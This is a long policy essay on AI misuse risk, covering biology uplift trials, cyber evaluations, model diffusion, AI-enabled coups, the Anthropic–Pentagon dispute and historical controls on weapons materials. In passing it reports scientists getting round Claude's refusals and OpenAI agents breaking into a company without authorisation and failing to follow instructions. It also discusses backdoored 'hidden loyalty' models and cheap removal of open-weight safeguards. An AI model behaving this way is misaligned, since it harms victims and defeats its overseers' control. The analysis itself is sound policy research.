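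When attackers and defenders put little effort into searching for software flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly help attackers. When both put in a lot of effort, defenders find nearly all the flaws and leave attackers few to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI that finds flaws automatically to follow this pattern, provided that defenders eventually find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. If both sides use similar tools and therefore find the same flaws, defenders do better still. But a hospital that installs only four out of five patches remains exposed, however good the tools become.

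The model also shows why a head start helps defenders. If attackers have found 50 flaws, they can use 25 of them when defenders have also found 50, but only 5 when defenders have found 90.

The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do this against missiles, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would get in each other's way. If each interceptor hits half the time and the ship fires two at every missile, a quarter of the missiles get past on average. If the attacker then goes from 10 missiles to 100 and the ship from 20 interceptors to 200, the average number that get past rises from 2.5 to 25.

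Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Defences that have to stop each attempt separately seem closer to the missile case. If checks on laboratories and DNA orders stopped 99 per cent of attempts, ten attempts would lead to 0.1 successes on average, and 1,000 would lead to 10. Wide access to AI could therefore be dangerous even if it made no single attacker much more skilled, because more people might try.

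Tabarrok, who criticizes Bostrom's surveillance state, doubts that technology usually changes the balance between offense and defense much. Deaths in war as a share of population show no clear trend since 1400, although weapons have changed enormously. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* grants that this stability is interesting but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. If attackers had an overwhelming advantage, for example, a country might surrender at once and few people would die. The record also mostly covers states, which risk their own cities when they attack, so it is a poor guide to what a lone attacker might do.

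### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The score doesn't show that a beginner could use the model to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the largest randomised trial of its kind.

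One study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked four hours a day in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught them any techniques, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

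Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

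Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. By the end, participants with AI had less faith in it than they had in the second week, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it can't rule out a smaller one that still matters. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a companion survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record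 of prediction. The forecasts were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

The trial's design also made some things easier for participants than they would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But the trial may understate the danger in other ways, since participants had only four hours of training in using AI and many never showed the models a photograph of their work.

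On computer-based tasks, AI helped much more. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so many novices were not getting the most out of the models.

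In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) study the trial's transcripts and notebooks and doubt one interpretation of the two results, which is that beginners lack the hands-on skill to do harm. One task began with a planning step that needed only a computer. Of the 60 AI users who reached this step, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen the right materials. But many of them had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and only 29 went on to use a workable plan. Twelve of these succeeded, which is 20 per cent of the 60 but 41 per cent of those who used a workable plan.

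If all 60 had started with a sound plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose badly may also have been worse at lab work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI models released in 2026 no longer make several of the planning mistakes that misled participants, so the trial's most reassuring result may already be out of date.

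Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to biological harm need only basic laboratory skills. They draw on long laboratory experience, which is valuable, but nobody has tested their claim in a trial.

### What developers report about stronger models

Nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models, so the public depends largely on what developers say about their own products. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare expertise needed to create new ones.

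Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, as having reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not CB-2. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It gave Claude Opus 5 the same classification in July. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons.

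Anthropic's admission about Mythos 5 is more credible because the company has a commercial interest in finding its models safe enough to sell. But CB-1 is partly a precautionary label, and it doesn't show how many beginners would succeed. The later judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 relies heavily on a small number of experts, and Anthropic has published no outside review of it. Standard tests are not much help. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter most for real-world risk.

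The more immediate danger may come from people who already have laboratories. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, makes this point in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report based on an article in The Guardian, where she says that AI amplifies expertise but doesn't remove the need for it. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Some got around the restrictions after Claude refused them, though legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics.

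Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic blocked the research even though no law required it to. Anthropic could see what the scientists were doing only because Claude runs on its servers. If the scientists had downloaded an open-weight model, nobody would have noticed.

### Cyberattacks and restricted release

The evidence that AI helps attackers is stronger for computer security than for biology, because an AI system can carry out the whole attack itself. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. Mythos Preview completed the 32 steps needed to take over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed them. The range had no active defenders, so the result applies more to poorly protected networks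 than to banks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company without authorisation.

Developers have responded by restricting access. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions to approved testers. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available, but with separate programs called classifiers that check for attempts to use it for cyber work. These measures give defenders the kind of head start that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model favours.

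Restricted release works only while the developer runs the model. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team tested several open-weight models and found them quite comparable to the leading models. She says removing their safeguards was cheap and "actually pretty trivial". She adds that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path to a biological attack, and that closed models are not tamper-proof either. The path to a software attack is much shorter, because attackers need no rare materials and can try again after a failure.

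### How long a head start lasts

The cost of matching an existing AI model falls quickly. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability each year. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders stay ahead.

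If costs fall tenfold every two years, a model that costs a billion dollars today will cost 100 million in two years and 10 million in four. A developer that keeps spending a billion will have a much better model by then. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and that the time before it spreads is the best opportunity to prepare. These developers could use their better models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. However, Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology even a better model may not be enough for defence. Leading developers also gain less from further improvements once a weaker model is good enough to do serious harm.

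Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about 4 months. AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks. Both are shorter than the 9 months Cowen suggested to Acemoglu.

Falling training costs alone can't explain why models with published weights trail the leading ones by only 4 months. If costs fall tenfold every two years, a developer who relied only on cheaper training would need about two-thirds of the leader's budget to stay that close, and hardly anyone can spend that much. Small companies and criminals get nearly current models because a few developers can afford to train them, partly by learning from the leaders' methods, and then publish the weights. In the short run, therefore, the spread of capabilities depends heavily on a few developers' decisions to release their models, some of them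 made in China.

Nobody has shown that the same lag applies to biology, but if it did, an open-weight model with the abilities of Mythos 5 would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. In that time, a large software company can find and fix many flaws, but a country can't fit air filters in most of its buildings or build new vaccine factories.

### Keep capabilities scarce or prepare for their spread

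In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation. They would keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments keep track of nuclear materials. States would track advanced chips, developers would protect the weights of their most capable models from theft, and safeguards would stop customers from misusing the models.

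Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that this can last. As with a halt, falling costs would force governments to control more and more people. She recommends strengthening defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The leader's head start is such a buffer.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", object more strongly to nonproliferation. They think it concentrates power and makes society fragile, since a single leak can undo the restrictions. They prefer resilience, which means preparing many institutions to prevent harm, limit it and recover. For example, email providers can filter out fraudulent messages whether or not an AI model wrote them.

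Some programmes already combine the two approaches. RAND's plan for biology would manage access to information, screen orders for genetic material, detect misuse early and prepare a rapid response. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to stop AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

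Toner's plan also needs some restriction, because there would be no buffer if developers published the weights of every new model as soon as they finished training it. Supporters of nonproliferation, in turn, need defences for when restriction fails. In practice, the two sides disagree about how long to hold a capability back and how much control over people is acceptable to achieve that. The answers should differ by field. For cyber tasks, a delay of several months followed by wide release looks reasonable, because defenders can use the time and then need the tools themselves. In biology, defences take years to develop and most people don't need help with dangerous pathogens, so the case for withholding that help is much stronger.

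A repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models could change minds on both sides. If 27 per cent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, as forecasters expected last time, while novices without it stayed near 7 per cent, supporters of adaptation would have good reason to oppose open-weight models with those abilities. A trial of the original size could detect a difference that large. If a large enough trial found no difference, supporters of nonproliferation would lose much of their case about beginners. Because so few people complete the tasks, that trial would need more than 300 participants in each group, about four times as many as before, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would still provide little evidence about the trained scientists who worry Lentzos.

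The effect of wide access on cyberattacks will soon be measurable. Once open-weight models can do what Mythos Preview did on AISI's range, investigators can check whether break-ins at hospitals, schools and small companies increase. If they don't because providers repaired their systems in time, the argument for adaptation becomes much stronger. If organisations still take longer to install repairs than open-weight models take to catch up, a head start of 4 to 7 months is too short for them, and governments would have reason to lengthen it or to make software suppliers install the repairs themselves.

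## How AI could help a few people take or keep power

Withholding a dangerous model from the public leaves it with a company, a government or both. Whether that is safer depends on what a small group could do with it. In the past, even the most ruthless small groups needed many other people to carry out their orders.

### The people a ruler needs

A ruler needs soldiers who will use force, officials who will carry out decisions, informers who will report dissent and taxpayers who will pay for them. East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, together about one person in 60. Somebody had to recruit the informers, read their reports and decide which ones to believe, and any of these people could be lazy, frightened or sympathetic to the person they were watching.

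Language models could read everyone's messages and pick out those critical of the government, doing much of the work of informers. AI in government agencies could carry out orders that officials might refuse. Armed drones and robots could do some of the work of soldiers. If machines produced most of a country's wealth, a ruler would also depend less on taxpayers.

Kulveit and colleagues described how governments and companies could gradually stop needing people. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers what the rich and powerful might do then. They would have a reason to reverse reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho mentions the samurai, highly skilled swordsmen who were eventually no match for conscripted peasants with rifles. Robots could reverse the effect of rifles, which made ordinary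 men more useful to governments.

He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. It also requires more than software, because a language model can't do physical jobs such as guarding a ministry.

### How totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a totalitarian government could last indefinitely. In a summary of his argument on Econlib (2005), he writes that the best thing about such regimes is that the main ones did not last long. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

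Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, emphasizes succession and the existence of freer countries. A new leader may not share the old one's convictions, and people struggle to keep believing in a system when those in neighboring countries are visibly richer and happier.

AI could make a dictator's death less likely to end repression. If the police consisted largely of AI systems that still followed his instructions, his successors would have less freedom to relax them. But somebody has to be able to change those instructions, since even a dictator makes mistakes he wants to correct, and whoever can change them after his death could also end the repression. AI could also block foreign news and identify the people who look for it, although the leaders would still know how other countries live. Defeat in war would remain possible unless one country gained an overwhelming military lead.

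Even without AI, a world government would remove both foreign armies and foreign examples. Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. Spread evenly, that is about one chance in 20,000 each year. He admits this is guesswork, and he wrote long before today's AI. More usefully, he warns that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse one. This warning applies directly to the global governance in Bostrom's argument.

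### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some of the most detailed evidence on how rulers use AI comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares news records of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019. The purchasing records include about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

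Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a Chinese administrative district, rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events in a quarter), purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations, or about 0.7 contracts compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. When Beraja and colleagues used only the variation in unrest that local weather could predict, the effect grew to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Police who bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits did desk work, because the software was replacing some of the people needed on patrol.

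It is harder to establish whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy the most facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that tends to bring people onto the streets when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition. The table shows the expected unrest, calculated from their estimates, in standard deviations above or below the average.

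| Police technology already bought | Average weather | Weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount | 0 | +0.92 |
| More facial recognition | −0.01 | +0.68 |
| More facial recognition and more cameras | +0.25 | +0.59 |

"More" means one standard deviation above the average. Extra facial recognition reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by more than half when combined with cameras. Cameras alone had no such effect. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

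The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from almost nothing to about half. In average weather, extra facial recognition changed little, and places with more of both technologies had somewhat more unrest, perhaps because the police equip the places they worry about. The technology seems to have suppressed sudden outbreaks without removing people's reasons to protest. News records may miss events, although Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest.

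Beraja and colleagues found that repression also helped the industry. Two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, and many of them were for commercial customers. The company's chance of starting to export also tripled. A government that buys tools to control its own citizens can therefore help create a supplier for other governments. They do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

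### Seizing power in a democracy

The Chinese police were helping a government that was already secure. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

One risk is AI that is loyal to an individual. A president could order military AI systems that put his commands above the law, and justify the rush by pointing to a foreign rival automating its own army. Drones built to obey him would carry out an order to surround parliament that human officers might refuse.

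An AI could also have a hidden loyalty. An executive or an engineer could train a model to behave lawfully in every test but serve one person when there was a chance to take power. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a government might install it throughout its army without knowing about the loyalty. There is some evidence that this is technically possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, although it was much simpler than planning a coup.

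The third route is exclusive access. Suppose the heads of one company or government project had the only AI that could outperform the best human strategists, hackers and weapons designers. They could run huge numbers of copies and plan in secret, with few human staff who might inform on them. If AI also did the research that improved AI, their lead could grow before anyone outside noticed.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to make models refuse to help with coups, even when the company's own executives ask. They recommend outside audits to check models for hidden loyalties, and security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with a model. They also want several institutions to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that a legislature or court could use AI to check the executive branch. Armies, they say, should buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person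 should be able to command all of an army's AI systems.

There is only a fairly small conflict between sharing AI capabilities and keeping them away from terrorists. Giving a model to twenty supervised institutions does much more to prevent a coup than giving it to one, and adds far less to the danger of misuse than publishing its weights. A bigger difficulty is that the people who would have to adopt these safeguards are often the people those safeguards are meant to restrain. A rule that AI must obey the law also leaves open who decides what is lawful and what happens when the law allows too much.

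### Anthropic and the Pentagon

These questions reached the American courts in 2026. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In January 2026 it asked to use them without restriction for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 pm on 27 February to agree.

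Anthropic's chief executive refused a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted foreign intelligence work and most military uses but excluded fully autonomous weapons, which he considered too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans. He argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

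The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance", since analysing purchased records can be legal under the rules Amodei described.

On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record justifying these steps as "slim".

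Anthropic also challenged the label in a separate case, about a different legal power, in a federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the label while the case continued. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, welcomed the decision. Fox News quotes him making the government's main argument, that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". In September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the label depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but they accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block functions the department considered authorised and necessary.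 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

The government has a serious democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. An army that can't inspect its software also has good reason to worry about restrictions it doesn't know about. This resembles the problem of hidden loyalties, although Anthropic stated its two restrictions openly. The department could have met that concern by choosing another supplier. It went much further by forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic at all.

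MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials, who complain that Hegseth announced the decision four days before making the formal determination. They also argue that no developer can promise safeguards if the department could apply the same label in response to any safeguard it dislikes.

Anthropic's refusal resembled an official's refusal to carry out an order, but it is a weaker protection. A government with several suppliers can turn to one that will agree, and punishing the company that refused makes future refusals riskier. A law against analysing purchased records in bulk would bind every supplier and the government itself, so the decision would not be left to a company.

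### Why surveillance may not be enough

In East Germany in 1989 and the Soviet Union in 1991, the state had enough information but could not rely on enough people to use force. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germans' discontent, but the regime still fell. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces did not shoot. In August 1991 a coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament.

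More recently, in November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, despite years of police investment in cameras and facial recognition. Within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. The technology may have helped the police find protesters afterwards, but it did not prevent the protests.

Rulers also receive bad information because people are afraid to tell them the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. AI would help with some of this by analyzing satellite images of fields, which are harder to fake than reports. It would help less with finding out what people think, because frightened people hide their views in the messages a model is trained on, and a camera can identify someone clapping at a rally without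 showing whether she means it.

Officials and officers may resist before machines replace them. A ruler needs their help to install the systems that would make them unnecessary, and generals usually understand what it means to lose command of their troops. They are likely to resist less if automation comes gradually and the ruler can point to a foreign threat to justify each step.

Opponents can also use AI, for example to search leaked documents or translate reports for foreign newspapers. Beraja and colleagues cite research finding that earlier communication technologies and social media supported protest movements in many countries. But if opponents depend on a model that runs on a company's servers, the state may be able to monitor them or cut them off. Open-weight models avoid this problem, but the same lack of oversight makes them more dangerous in biology.

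Misalignment also makes a coup harder. OpenAI had complete authority over the agents that attacked Hugging Face and still could not make them follow their instructions. Someone who planned to seize a country with AI soldiers would have to trust them more than OpenAI could trust its agents, because plotters can be killed if a coup fails. Better alignment would remove this obstacle, so reducing the risk from misalignment could increase the risk of a coup unless rules about whom AI may obey are adopted at the same time.

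The strongest evidence concerns AI that helps existing governments watch people, and it suggests a moderate effect. Nobody has yet used AI to replace soldiers and police like those whose refusal to follow orders ended the Moscow coup. If armies began authorizing AI systems to use force inside their own countries, with no human able to refuse, that would matter far more than governments buying more surveillance cameras.

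## How democracies have controlled dangerous technologies

Democracies have long tried to keep dangerous technologies away from people who would misuse them, and they have mostly managed it without monitoring everyone. They have relied on targeted control, meaning rules on particular materials, equipment, facilities or suppliers. Their record with nuclear material, chemical weapons, pathogens, explosives and encryption includes serious failures, which help to show where similar controls on AI could work.

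### Nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both come from large, unusual plants. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations much as an accountant checks a warehouse. For a given period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

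IAEA inspectors check whether a "significant quantity" of nuclear material is missing, meaning 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA defines this as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* warns that many people mistake it for the minimum a bomb needs.

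Inspectors can count fuel rods, but they have to weigh and sample powders and liquids. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the accounts are wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also seals containers and installs cameras inside plants.

Inspectors may also discover a diversion too late. The IAEA estimates that a government with everything else ready could turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, but the agency's goal, as it reminded Iran in a letter (IAEA 2025), is to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month. Converting low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power stations, would take 3 to 12 months.

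International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. They deal with plant operators and officials. The IAEA reached a conclusion about 175 of the 190 states where it worked. The other 15 declare little or no nuclear material and still have an old form of agreement that gives inspectors too little information to reach one.

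Iraq exposed the system's largest gap. Inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material near Baghdad and found nothing missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a secret weapons programme that had been trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA responded with a programme to check whether states' declarations are complete, which led in 1997 to a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. According to a European Union statement to the agency's board, the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use in 75 states and is still evaluating 63 more.

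Abdul Qadeer Khan's network exploited another gap. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network bought parts from workshops and traders in several countries, and many of the parts looked like ordinary precision engineering. In 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge components to Libya, and the following year the UN Security Council required all states to outlaw such dealings by private groups. By then Libya had designs and thousands of parts, but it had not produced enriched uranium in quantity, so material remained the bottleneck even after the knowledge had spread.

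The treaty also does little to constrain the countries that already had the bomb. In the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, inspectors can visit only the facilities that the government offers. The United States and China also lead in AI, so a similar agreement on AI would have to bind two governments that this treaty exempts.

### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are harder to separate from ordinary industry, because many of their ingredients are also used to make pesticides, plastics or ink. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore bans the weapons and makes companies account for the chemicals. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains that companies, universities and public bodies supply the figures for Britain's yearly declarations. The declarations go to the Organisation for the Prohibition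 of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors. Even a plant that makes no listed chemical must declare itself if it produces more than 200 tonnes a year of most other organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) planned 200 industry inspections in 2024 and again in 2025. Diplomat Magazine gives an earlier figure of 241 a year, spread over more than 80 countries with relevant plants. People who buy paint or weedkiller don't notice these inspections. Companies tolerate them partly because the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it, so their country's membership protects their exports.

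Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the weapons Syria declared. But OPCW (2026) reports that the declaration was "neither accurate nor complete" and that the organisation spent more than 11 years asking about the gaps. OPCW (2025) concludes that the former Syrian authorities continuously tried to mislead the organisation and failed. Even so, it could not find or destroy what they had hidden until the government fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) reports that more than 100 places may have been involved, and that inspectors have visited 20 of them since March 2025.

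The worst chemical attack by a private group came before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. It had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own factory, and it bought chemicals through front companies. The convention's inspectors would probably not have found the factory, since the cult would not have declared it. But the police had clues before the subway attack. Sarin had killed several people in the city of Matsumoto nine months earlier, neighbours had complained about fumes from the cult's compound, and the police had found traces of a sarin by-product nearby. They could have stopped the attack without watching anyone outside the cult, but Japan had no law against making sarin, and they were wary of searching a religious organisation.

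### Dangerous pathogens

In the United States, any organisation that wants to hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax or ricin, must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. The FBI checks the records of each person who applies for access, and the programme must approve every transfer between laboratories. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people were approved, about one for every 38,000 Americans. That year the programme refused 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. It also made 196 inspections and notified the FBI of 14 matters for possible investigation.

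The programme reports that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and nobody in the general public has fallen ill, from this work in regulated laboratories. That is a good safety record, but it doesn't show how many attacks the programme has prevented. A records check also can't identify a future attacker whose record is clean. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist with authorised access, who kept working with dangerous pathogens for years afterwards. He died before trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

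Pathogens also turn up outside registered laboratories because many occur in nature. For example, a hospital that identifies anthrax in a patient then possesses the pathogen. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* mentions at least 100 such discoveries at unregistered facilities since 2003.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop a huge Soviet weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972, which bans biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. It then built up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation at the centre of a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir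 Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Negotiations to add inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

### Ingredients for explosives

Explosives are the hardest of the physical cases, because their ingredients are sold in ordinary shops. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars the public from buying certain chemicals above a set concentration. A member country may license individuals to buy some of them, after considering what they need the chemical for, how they will store it and whether they have a criminal record. Licences last at most three years, and applicants can appeal against a refusal. Farmers and businesses need no licence, but they must show who they are and say what they want the chemical for, and the seller must judge whether that use fits their trade.

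Sellers keep these details for 18 months. They must report a suspicious purchase within 24 hours, even if they refused it. A customer might arouse suspicion by being vague about the purpose, wanting an unusual quantity or insisting on paying a large sum in cash. Online marketplaces must report too, but under the regulation their duties should not amount to general monitoring. For most people, the effect is a weaker product on the shelf. Some lose a product altogether. Gardeners who once killed weeds with sodium chlorate can no longer get it, even with a licence.

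An earlier, looser version of these rules had mixed results. A European Parliament summary reports that fewer of the chemicals were on the market, that suppliers suffered no significant losses and that sellers reported more suspicious purchases. The increase in reports could reflect better detection, more plots or more cautious sellers. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) acknowledges that people went on making explosives from these chemicals, and says homemade explosives featured in the vast majority of terrorist attacks in the EU. That claim is somewhat overstated, because it counts the 2004 Madrid bombings, which used stolen mining dynamite. But the Paris attackers of 2015 did make their own explosives, a year after the first rules began to apply.

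Europe tolerates these failures because a homemade bomb usually kills dozens of people at most. A control that stopped nine plots in ten would be a success against bombs, but it would be disastrously inadequate against a pathogen that could kill millions.

### Encryption

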